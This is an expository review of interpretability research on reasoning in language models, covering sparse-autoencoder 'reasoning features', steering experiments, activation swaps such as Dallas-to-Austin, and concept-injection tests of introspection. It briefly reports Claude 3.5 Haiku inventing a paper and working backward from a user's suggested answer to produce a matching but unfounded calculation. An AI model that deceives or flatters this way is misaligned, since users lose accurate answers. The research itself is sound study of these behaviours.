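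### The search for counterexamples

Context-dependent features might meet the criteria, so Ma and colleagues looked for texts that would show they did not. They examined 248 of the 364 features left in the main configurations. Gemini 3 Pro received each feature's strongest tokens and excerpts, proposed a pattern that the feature might respond to, and wrote two kinds of text. A text that contained the pattern but no reasoning counted as a false positive if the feature's activation rose above half the maximum it reached on reasoning text. A paraphrase of reasoning that had activated the feature counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early if it had found three false positives and three false negatives.

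None of the 248 features passed, nor did any of the 126 the team examined in the other configurations. One feature in Gemma-3-4B was strongly active on a passage that begins "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers" and identifies subtraction as the way to find how many of her 7 stickers Jane has left after giving away 4. The feature was also active on a sentence in which the writer first comprehensively stocked the break room with coffee to support the developers effectively. It was almost inactive on a paraphrase of the sticker passage, which says that Jane starts with 7 stickers and gives away 4, so subtraction gives the number left. Gemini concluded that the feature responds to "I" and "first" together with adverbs such as "effectively", which seems right.

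Other counterexamples are less convincing. Some of the text that is supposed to contain no reasoning explains what hikers need to do first to cross a mountain pass safely, or how to wrap plates so that they don't break during a move. Many accounts, including Buckner's with its example of a lioness, count working out the means to an end as reasoning. Conversely, one paraphrase only states that healthcare benefits from machine learning and lists some applications. It may keep the content of the original, but it doesn't work anything out, so perhaps a reasoning feature should be inactive on it.

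The search is also a demanding test, because Gemini had information about what a feature responds to and could use it to target the feature's weak points. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature might well fail too, if a paraphrase described the bridge without naming it. Ma and colleagues applied the search only to candidate reasoning features, and not to any features whose labels are undisputed, so we can't tell how much of the 100% failure rate is due to the features and how much to the test.

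The dictionaries may also cause some of the failure. An ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations one token at a time, which strongly favors features that represent individual words. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They chose a backtracking feature in each dictionary, then removed words such as "wait" from the test passages but left the change of plan. A passage-level feature still detected 66% of the passages, while features from two token-level dictionaries detected under 5%. The passage-level feature also largely ignored text that kept the words but had no change of plan. This nearly meets the second and third criteria, although the researchers fixed the test texts in advance and did not search for a feature's weak points.

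This feature detects backtracking in text that the model reads. A reader who notices that a novel's detective has changed her mind need not have solved anything. The three criteria likewise concern only which texts activate a feature, so a feature could meet all of them and play no part when the model works out an answer. Conversely, a feature that carried out a single kind of step, such as multiplication, would do part of the reasoning but fail the first criterion, because it would be inactive on most reasoning.

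### Steering the top candidates

Ma and colleagues also steered the three highest-ranked features for mathematics in Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, adding each one at twice its maximum value. Accuracy in per cent:

| Steered feature | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 37.9 |
| 1053 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| 578 | 26.7 | 33.3 |

The paper's abstract describes these as "minimal changes", though the main text adds "or degradations". "Minimal" is fair for feature 578 but not for the other two. On AIME, the worst result is a fall from eight correct answers to three, but with only 30 questions, some of that could be chance. On the 198 GPQA questions used, feature 1053 cut correct answers from 75 to 27. Guessing would give about 50, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

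The most likely explanation is that the steering was too strong and damaged the text. If so, the experiment shows that raising these features this far does not help, but it is little evidence about whether they matter for reasoning. Learning more would require testing weaker settings and random directions of the same size. The paper presents the experiment as a supplement, and its argument doesn't depend on the result.

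### Why a sparse code might keep the cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect cue words in the dictionary. Suppose that the activation on a piece of reasoning has two parts:

h = a v + b g

Here *v* is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", and *a* is its strength. The second part, of typical size *b*, represents everything that differs between ways of writing the reasoning. In the model, *g* is random and spreads evenly over *n* directions. The dictionary contains exactly the right directions, so any loss must come from the sparsity penalty λ.

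In this setting, the penalty reduces the size of every coordinate by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. It works like a flat fee on bank transfers, which hardly affects one large transfer but can swallow many small ones. The cue is one large coordinate and keeps *a* − λ/2. The varied part consists of *n* small coordinates with a typical size of *b*/√*n* each. The theorem states that the expected share of the varied part that survives, measured by squared size, is at most

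2φ(u) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. With λ/*b* = 0.2, the fee is 0.1*b*. At 100 directions, a typical coordinate is also 0.1*b*, but at 900 it is only a third of that. An intermediate step of the proof also gives the exact share, which is well below the bound:

| Directions of variation | Upper bound on the share kept | Exact share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% | 15% |
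| 400 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 900 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

If the cue is as strong as the varied part (*a* = *b*), it keeps 81% by the same measure, however many directions there are. Some autoencoders keep only the *K* largest coordinates instead of using such a penalty. The team proves a weaker bound for these, under which a code that keeps 10 coordinates retains at most about 19% of a varied part with 900 directions.

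The calculation is correct, but its result depends heavily on the assumption that the varied part has no preferred direction. If all reasoning shared a direction for drawing a conclusion, the sparse code would keep that direction just as it keeps the cue. The theorem therefore describes what happens if reasoning has no stable direction, but can't show that it has none. Ma and colleagues describe the theorem's value as motivational. It also helps those who believe that models reason, because whatever the sparse code drops is still in the model's activations, where later layers can use it. If a model reasoned in this varied way, its dictionary would miss most of that reasoning.

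### Two studies of different features

He and colleagues conclude that their features are linked to "reasoning computation, not surface formatting". This does not necessarily contradict Ma and colleagues, because the two studies select different features and test different things about them. Ma and colleagues compare finished reasoning with unrelated web text, then vary the text to see what activates a feature. He and colleagues compare two prompts for the same question at the first token of the answer, keep the features that raise accuracy, then change those features to see what the model does.

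He and colleagues come closest to the second criterion with their format control. Asking for a step-by-step format without calculation did not make their feature in Llama-3.1-8B more active. This counts in the feature's favour, but the control covers one feature in one model, and it varies the instructions rather than the reasoning. Passing Ma and colleagues' insertion test wouldn't settle the matter either. Steering this feature makes "Let" the most likely first word. A feature that leads a model to write a cue word, but doesn't respond to cue words already in the text, would pass the insertion test and still be shallow.

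Researchers can't reliably infer what changing a feature will do from when it is active. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a standard kind of score ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%. Ordinary text shows only how a model responds to activations that occur naturally, and they prove that two models can agree on all of these but differ on activations that only steering produces. When they removed single features, predictions based on how the feature varied with the output had the right sign in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change.

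*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) takes from Freiesleben's work a definition of representation with two conditions. Part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present and if changing it changes the role the concept plays in the output. For example, part of a network would represent addition if it were active whenever the network added and the network could no longer add without it. Ma and colleagues found features that fail the first condition. Work by He and colleagues provides some evidence that other features meet the second.

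To decide between them, researchers would have to run both kinds of test on the same features. They could run the insertion test and the search for counterexamples on He and colleagues' features, with some undisputed features for comparison. They could then steer those features while holding the opening words fixed, so that steered and unsteered answers both begin with "Let's". If the two were equally accurate, steering would only be changing the opening. If the steered answers were still better, and random features didn't have the same effect, that would count against the cue explanation. The materials exist, because He and colleagues list their features for Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, which Ma and colleagues also studied, though at different layers. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

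So far, the cue explanation better fits the single feature in Llama-3.1-8B, because most of the benefit disappears if the steering comes after the first token.

### How far to trust labels and steering

Doubts about feature labels extend beyond reasoning. Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Templeton and colleagues' work with an open model, Llama 3.1, and public autoencoders. They could extract features and steer with them, but the results were sensitive to layer, steering strength and context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. They point out that the labels usually come from another language model, which is given the passages that activate a feature but not the feature's effect on the output. Steering tests that effect and is supposed to catch labeling mistakes.

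A single steering run may miss effects that appear only at other strengths. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a feature of Qwen3-1.7B. The passages that activated it most strongly suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At a moderate positive strength, it began to write like a contemplative philosopher instead, though often incoherently, and at twice that strength the disclaimers were gone. Gemma-2-2B made a similar switch, from disclaimers to a collective "we", but its text stayed coherent. A researcher who tried only one strength could have confirmed or rejected the label, depending on which strength they chose.

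They also found that standard checks for loops and length flagged no problems in some conditions where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. So although answers stayed long in He and colleagues' suppression experiment while accuracy collapsed, their length doesn't establish that everything except reasoning was intact. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), suppressing the most active features of a reasoning model consistently disrupted its mathematical formatting, including the box around the final answer. Such damage could lower a score even if the reasoning survived.

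Simple methods are often as good as features for controlling a model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues in which simple baselines steered models better than sparse autoencoders did. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of steering on more realistic tasks. In all three models, prompting beat every steering method at following instructions and completing follow-up requests. Steering sometimes improved reasoning on problems like those used to build the steering direction, but the gains often failed to carry over to other problems. Fang and colleagues' result is an exception, because steering controlled reasoning strategies better than written instructions did.

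When Lin and colleagues steered the model trained on R1's traces, features with a high *H* raised its MATH500 score by 4.6 percentage points, features with a low *H* by 3.8, and random features by 3.6. Most of the improvement evidently had little to do with which features they chose, so reporting only the first figure would have made the high-*H* features look much more important.

### Reasoning without a reasoning feature

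Ma and colleagues did not find a reasoning feature, but they do not rule out features that respond partly to cues and partly to reasoning, or reasoning that depends on many features at once. Some evidence supports the second possibility. When He and colleagues delayed the steering of ten features, the benefit faded gradually, whereas with a single feature it dropped sharply after the first token. Steering ten features also produced longer answers. They suggest that one feature can start the reasoning but that several sustain it.

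Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a clearer case outside reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre when they suppressed any one of three features. When they suppressed all three, 7 of 72 answers had placeholders where the content should have been, compared with only 6 of 2,400 when they disturbed the activations equally with random directions. Testing the features only one at a time would have led to the conclusion that none of them mattered.

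A model might also reason without having a feature that represents reasoning. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, a thinker who infers by modus ponens has the rule built in and doesn't need to represent it. In a language model, such a rule would presumably lie in the weights, which determine how one activation leads to the next. The activations would represent the premises and the conclusion, but they wouldn't need to represent the fact that the model is reasoning, so even a complete dictionary of features could lack one for reasoning. Researchers would have a better chance of finding features for what the rule operates on, such as the 48 in the bakery problem.

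## Changing an intermediate step inside the model

If a model solves the bakery problem without writing any steps, some part of its activations may represent the total of 48 rolls before it writes "42". Suppose a researcher finds that part and replaces it with the corresponding part from a problem whose total is 50. If the model subtracts the six sold rolls from whatever total it has reached, it should now answer 44.

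A vector that makes a model write "Let" is the same for every problem, so steering with it can't show how the model gets from one step to the next. Researchers can instead replace a specific premise or intermediate result and work out in advance what the new answer should be. If the answer should change from "42" to "44" and the model writes "44", damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because damage could stop it from writing "42" but would probably not produce the predicted answer.

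Some feature swaps are not tests of this kind. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein swapped features between two prompts for the same GSM8K problem, one with three worked solutions to other problems and one with only the question. Inserting features from the first prompt while the model processed the second made the correct answer more probable in Pythia-2.8B, but had no reliable effect in a model with 70 million parameters. Worked examples evidently leave something useful in the larger model's activations, but the experiment can't show what the model would have concluded from different numbers.

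To replace a step, researchers usually run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, save the activations from the second run and copy some of them into the first. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the activations at the same layer and token, the altered activation is

h' = h₁ + P(h₂ − h₁)

where *P* keeps the directions that are supposed to carry the step and discards the rest. If *P* keeps everything, *h'* is simply *h*₂. That can be misleading in a late layer, where *h*₂ may already contain the second answer. Copying it would change the output without showing how the model reached it.

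### When an internal state represents something

To call part of an activation "the 48" is to assume that it represents that number. Millière and Buckner describe three tests for such claims, using singular and plural verbs as their example. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should write "are", although the nearest noun is singular. The tests for whether it represents the subject as plural are:

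1. **Information:** a probe can tell from the activations whether the subject of a new sentence is singular or plural.
2. **Use:** if researchers erase this information and leave the rest intact, the model starts to write verbs that don't agree with their subjects.
3. **Error:** when the model wrongly writes a plural verb after a singular subject, the probe reads "plural", and shifting the activation to "singular" corrects the verb.

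The first test is not enough because information can be present in a model without affecting its behavior. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (2024), Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. With the right equipment, someone might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond doesn't represent the word. The second test rules out such cases. They cite a 2022 study in which erasing information about grammatical number impaired a model's verb agreement.

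The third test is needed because a representation must be capable of being wrong. Suppose that flies, and occasionally bees, trigger a certain state in a frog's brain. If the state stood for whatever triggers it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. Philosophers usually reply that the state has the function of detecting flies, because detecting flies helped the frog's ancestors eat. Training could give a model's internal states functions in a similar way. But the third test depends on a theory of this kind about what the state is for, and most experiments on language models go no further than the second test.

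### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general language model from Anthropic. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it wrote "Austin". It could have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or learned a direct link between the two cities.

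The team traced which features influenced the answer and found both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". The Dallas features also connected directly to "Austin". To check the route through Texas, the team suppressed groups of features in Haiku itself. The model named other state capitals when the Dallas features were suppressed, and wrote something that wasn't a capital when the features for naming one were suppressed.

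They then replaced the intermediate step with California, using features taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Other places worked too, but the features for those that weren't US states had to be activated more strongly.

The California features came from a prompt whose answer was Sacramento, so they may already have contained some information about that answer. Another of the team's experiments is less open to this objection. Haiku had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. The researchers replaced the features for size with features for heat taken from an English prompt, and the model wrote the opposite of "hot" in the language of the original prompt. Even if those features contained some information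 about "cold", that wouldn't by itself explain the French and Chinese answers.

They could also replace the operation. When they substituted synonym features for antonym features, the model gave a word that means "small" instead of its opposite, again in the right language. But this took about four times the features' natural strength, which put the model in a state that ordinary text would not produce, so the model may not work the same way in ordinary use.

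Models may not always take the longer route. Pan and colleagues describe research in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed the direct shortcuts. In other work, Llama 2 models reliably recalled the intermediate item but often failed to use it.

Models sometimes fail because they complete an intermediate step too late. If a model identifies Texas only in a late layer, too few layers may remain to look up the capital. One group copied the late result back into an earlier layer and let the model continue, which corrected some of the answers. This resembles the error test, except that the internal state was late rather than wrong.

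Lindsey and colleagues report that Haiku has some features that represent being able to answer a question and others that represent being unable to. Familiar names switch off the "unable to answer" features. When asked for a paper by a researcher whose name it recognised, the model made one up. The team found some evidence that the familiar name had wrongly led the model to treat the question as one it could answer. Changing these features directly could also make the model respond as if it had information it lacked.

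### A word chosen before the line

The team also asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model completed the second as "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

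In 25 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. One poem begins with the moon's gentle light, and Haiku's own second line ended with "peaceful night". With "green" inserted, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line makes sense but no longer rhymes, so the model was writing towards the inserted word rather than choosing a rhyme at the end of the line. In the rabbit couplet, inserting "green" had an effect only at the line break. The "rabbit" features at the line break also raised the probability of "like", which comes earlier in the line and introduces the comparison.

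This is good evidence against the view that language models never plan beyond the next word. Choosing words because they lead to a planned ending is a simple case of working out the means to an end, so it is closer to what Buckner calls inference than to modus ponens. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the team's tools may have missed the plan.

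### Sums and hints

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two paths. One estimates the sum as near 92, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Textbooks explain addition this way, and the model presumably learned the explanation from such texts, separately from learning to add.

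The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In one example, the model has to fill in the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the correct year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, which gives a number ending in 8, the model wrote 1998. This is perhaps the team's clearest case of an answer changing to match the substituted feature. The original feature's activity in different kinds of text also shows that the model doesn't keep a separate method for each, even though this feature handles only one pair of digits.

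Another problem asked for five times the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. The user said that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the answer 4. The researchers found that it had got 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model's value for the cosine away from 0.8. When the researchers varied the user's suggestion, the model's steps consistently led to the new suggestion. For an easy square root, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

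The division is correct, and on some accounts the step from "the answer is 4" to "the cosine is 0.8" would count as an inference. But the written steps go the other way, from the cosine to the answer, so they give no independent support for the 4. On Boghossian's account, the model can't have concluded that the answer is 4 from a cosine it derived from the 4.

### What the tracing misses

The researchers trace these steps in a substitute network rather than in Haiku itself (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). The substitute has 30 million features and is trained to imitate the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. They follow how its features influence one another, then test the results on Haiku.

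The best substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of test prompts. The team had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. For each prompt they study closely, they add corrections that make the two outputs match exactly. But nobody can interpret the corrections, and two systems can produce the same output in different ways. The substitute also copies the original's attention without explaining it, so the tracing can't show why Haiku attended to the user's suggested answer.

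The swaps therefore matter more than the diagrams, because the final answer after a swap comes from Haiku itself. Even so, Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, which they describe as proof that certain mechanisms exist. These cases show that a general language model sometimes reaches an answer through an intermediate step it doesn't write down, but not how often it does so.

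### Procedures that ignore content

The Dallas case shows a model using an intermediate step, but the step from Texas to Austin recalls a fact rather than applying a general rule. The strongest evidence for general rules comes from a small network trained on a single task. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer network with 37.8 million parameters to follow chains of variables. Each program has 16 assignments, after which the network must give the value of one variable. The chain to the answer has up to four links, and other chains are included as distractions.

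Accuracy rose from about 12% to 56% as the network learned to give the number on the first or second line, and later rose to over 99.9%. To find out what it had learned, the researchers changed the number at the start of a chain, say from "b = 8" to "b = 3", and copied activations from the network's run on the new program into its run on the old one. If the rest of the chain is "q = b" and "z = q", the network's answer for *z* should change from 8 to 3. Copying activations at the tokens along the chain had this effect, first in the early links and then, a layer or so deeper, in the later ones. One attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens, took part in both the second and third links, which suggests that the network repeats a similar operation.

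The team also found separate groups of directions for numbers and for variable names. Swapping only the number directions changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%. A procedure that works for any variable and any number fits Shea's definition of computation that does not depend on content. Millière and Buckner, one of whom worked on the study, leave open whether the procedure meets the stricter definition of a bare inferential transition.

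The network kept its early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it usually took the number straight from there, and it used the general procedure only when the shortcut would fail. The account of that procedure is incomplete, because in chains of four links the researchers could not trace the number past the second link, although the network still answered correctly.

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for a similar procedure in GPT-2 Medium, a small model trained on ordinary text. They gave the model incomplete arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They measured how much higher it scored "C" than "B" as the next word, and searched for the circuit (the subset of the network's parts) that produced this difference. Early layers favoured "B", because the model was repeating the first premise. A later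 attention head detected that "B" had occurred twice and suppressed it, so "C" scored higher.

With letters, this circuit was necessary, because the preference for "C" fell without it, and sufficient, because it could produce the preference with the model's other attention heads disabled. With words, it was still necessary, but it was not sufficient if the premises were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Other parts of the model, which carry knowledge about the world, also influenced the answer. Changing the first term, which should make no difference, had almost no average effect with letters but a clear effect with words.

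The circuit works regardless of content, but it is a poor candidate for a rule of logic. A rule that only suppressed the repeated term would also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with "C", which doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues conclude that the mechanism involves no abstract logical rules. GPT-2 Medium was also poor at these arguments, choosing correctly in 67% of those of the main form, where guessing would give 50%, and in less than 10% of those of three other valid forms. The team found similar suppression in several other models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but more parts of the network contributed in larger models.

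Larger general models also seem to process logic problems in stages. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 11 rules, in problems of one or two steps. In one problem, A is true, B is false, and C stands for "not A or not B", so C is true. In a second version, B is true, so C is false. The researchers ran the models on the second version and copied in activations from the first, one token at a time.

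In Qwen3-8B, copying an activation moved the answer back towards "true" when it was done at B's truth value in the early layers, at the end of the formula in the middle layers, or at the end of the question in the late layers. Copying at other kinds of token had very little effect. Blanking out the facts, the formula or the question instead showed that the facts mattered earliest and the question last. This order held in all four models and when the formula came before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the text.

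These results come from much larger models than the work on syllogisms, but each swap is a weaker test than the one that produced "Sacramento". With only two possible answers, anything that makes "false" less likely makes "true" more likely. The researchers also analysed only pairs in which the model got both versions right. With the facts first, that was 75% of pairs for Qwen3-8B but only 35% for Mistral-7B. Random guessing would give 25%, so Mistral may have got some of its pairs right by luck. The experiment mainly shows where the information is at each stage, and gives much less evidence about how the model turns "A is true" and "B is false" into a value for C.

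### Many small rules

In arithmetic, researchers have looked more closely at the operation itself, and it doesn't resemble a single procedure. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four general language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In Llama3-8B, one neuron, a single unit of the network, is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, as in their running example, 226 − 68, and slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number.

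The rules can give the answer only in combination. For example, if one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results below 165, only 158 satisfies all three. The team calls this a "bag of heuristics". They could assign 91% of the most important neurons in Llama3-8B to some recognisable pattern.

They tested the idea by disabling the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on sums that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell by less. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling just 25 neurons per layer that matched a given sum reduced accuracy almost to zero. When Llama3-8B made mistakes, it usually had enough relevant neurons, but together they contributed slightly less to the correct answer.

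Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums. That seems right, and it makes the models hard to place in the philosophical debate. Each rule covers many sums, including ones the model has never seen, but unlike column subtraction, it is tied to particular numbers. Buckner allows inference to work by rules of thumb, so he could accept this as a kind of inference, but anyone who requires one rule that applies regardless of content could not. People also estimate a result and check its last digit, though they can usually fall back on the method they learned at school. The models in the study process numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, which makes column subtraction harder to learn, so models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

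The Othello network is a similar case. It adjusted its next move when researchers flipped a piece in its activations, but later research found that it relies on many local rules. Millière and Buckner still say it has a world model in a minimal sense, because its internal states mirror the structure of the board and its success depends on those states. But they see no evidence that it plays out future moves to choose its next one.

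The two findings about Othello are compatible. If the model uses many small rules that each depend on a few squares, flipping a piece will change the output of every rule that depends on that square, and the next move will still usually be legal. So a successful swap shows that the model uses the content of a step, but not whether one general rule or many narrow ones connect that step to the next. The same is true of the swap from Texas to California.

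Training may explain why the smallest network learned the cleanest general procedure. Wu and colleagues designed their programs so that shortcuts would often fail, which meant a general method could improve the network's results a lot. Shortcuts fail less often on ordinary text. Pan and colleagues report that networks learning to combine facts tend to move from memorising to a general method only if the training data contain enough examples of combined facts, and that natural text often contains too few. Adding artificial examples can bring about the change. If training does explain the difference, a general language model may well have general procedures for some kinds of problem and only a bag of heuristics for others.

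## Whether models notice and correct steered thoughts

When researchers swapped Texas for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento" without remarking that anything was wrong. Some accounts of reasoning require more than moving from one step to the next. Boghossian's taking condition requires a thinker to take her premises to support her conclusion, and the logician that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe can reject a step her own mind has just made. Steering lets researchers test for something similar in language models, because they know where the added thought came from. If they add the concept of bread to a model's activations when nothing in the conversation gives it a reason to think about bread, they can check whatever the model writes about that thought against what they added.

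### Injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) ran this test on Anthropic's Claude models. To get a direction for a word, he recorded a model's activation at the end of a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He injected the direction from just before the question until the end of the answer. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before mentioning the word, because a model steered towards bread tends to write about bread and could infer the injection from its own text.

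Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The models usually didn't report weak injections. Strong injections dominated the answer. For example, injecting "vegetables" made the model write that fruits and vegetables were good for it. In one failed trial where the injected concept was "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

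The ability also depends on the prompt. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injection. Researchers can check only whether the model detected the injection and named the right concept. Opus 4.1 described injected thoughts as feeling like a light switched on in a dark room, but that description may be invented.

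In another experiment, Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and then filled in the answer himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it typically replied that it was an accident. But when he injected "bread" into the activations on the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as its own and invented an explanation of why it had come to mind. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the answer, did not have the same effect.

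The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations, as well as the text, to judge whether it meant a word. Its mistake is reasonable, since a representation of bread just before the answer is good evidence that it was about to say "bread". This effect was strongest slightly over halfway through the network, at a layer where the detection test worked less well. Lindsey concludes that models have several separate mechanisms for such tasks rather than one general ability to examine their own states.

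### The bias towards yes

An injection might make a model say that it detects a thought only because it makes the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked for this by asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which the answer is no, and found no increase in yes answers. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, did find this effect in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it whether it had detected an injected thought and whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injections raised the score of "Yes" by almost exactly the same amount for both kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength.

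Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, the models reported an injection in 54% and 32% of coherent answers, respectively, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 trials. They showed little bias towards yes on simple factual questions, but considerable bias on questions that resembled the experiment. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the real question than to any of these, so it probably does detect some injections, but fewer than the reported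 rates suggest.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Injections hardly affected answers to easy questions, but they raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that the model often gets wrong. The increase on questions about injection was up to 39.1 points. An injection may raise the probability of "yes" partly by making the model less certain, and a model is presumably not very certain about its own activations even without one.

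*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives evidence that a bias towards yes can't be the whole explanation. If detection came from a single "yes" direction, a vector that triggered it should stop doing so when reversed. The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma3-27B often detected and steered the model with the difference between their vectors. In 23% of the pairs, the model reported an injection whether they added or subtracted this difference. They also traced part of the mechanism. By default, one group of features makes the model answer "No". Features in earlier layers respond to many injections and suppress this group, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

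This circuit was missing from the base model, which reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another family of models, the ability to tell the difference appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Later training may also hide this ability. Removing the direction that leads Gemma to refuse requests raised detection from 11% to 64%, and false alarms from zero to 7%. A model that denies noticing an injection may therefore just be repeating what it was trained to say about itself.

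### Asking where instead of whether

A general bias towards answering yes can't help a model identify which of several sentences a researcher has altered. Hahami and colleagues gave models five numbered sentences, injected a concept into one, and asked which it was. At the best combination of layer and strength, Llama-3.1-8B was right about 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But with ten sentences, its accuracy averaged only 17% across all settings, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

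This task may require very little of a model. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model with nine sentences. It identified the altered sentence 90% of the time when they injected at the first layer and 38% when they injected at the seventh. They also trained a simple probe to find the altered sentence from later activations. Even on networks with random weights, the probe was right 31.5% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A strong injection evidently leaves an easily detected trace, although this doesn't show that trained models use that trace to answer.

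Information can be present in a model's activations without reaching its answer. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, and none could tell real changes to its activations from sham ones better than chance. A probe could tell them apart with 75% accuracy in one of the models and 96% in another. After training on this specific task, a model succeeded almost perfectly. These models are much smaller than Opus 4.1 or Qwen3-235B, so the result doesn't contradict Lindsey's.

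### Something odd, but not what

Even when large open models report an injection, they usually can't name the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen named the right concept in at most 14% of coherent answers at any layer. Three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, but they should at least resemble the injected concept if the model had access to the content of the thought.

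The right answers may not come from introspection either. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects only that something is unusual and then guesses the concept, and that continued steering sometimes pushes it to name the right one.

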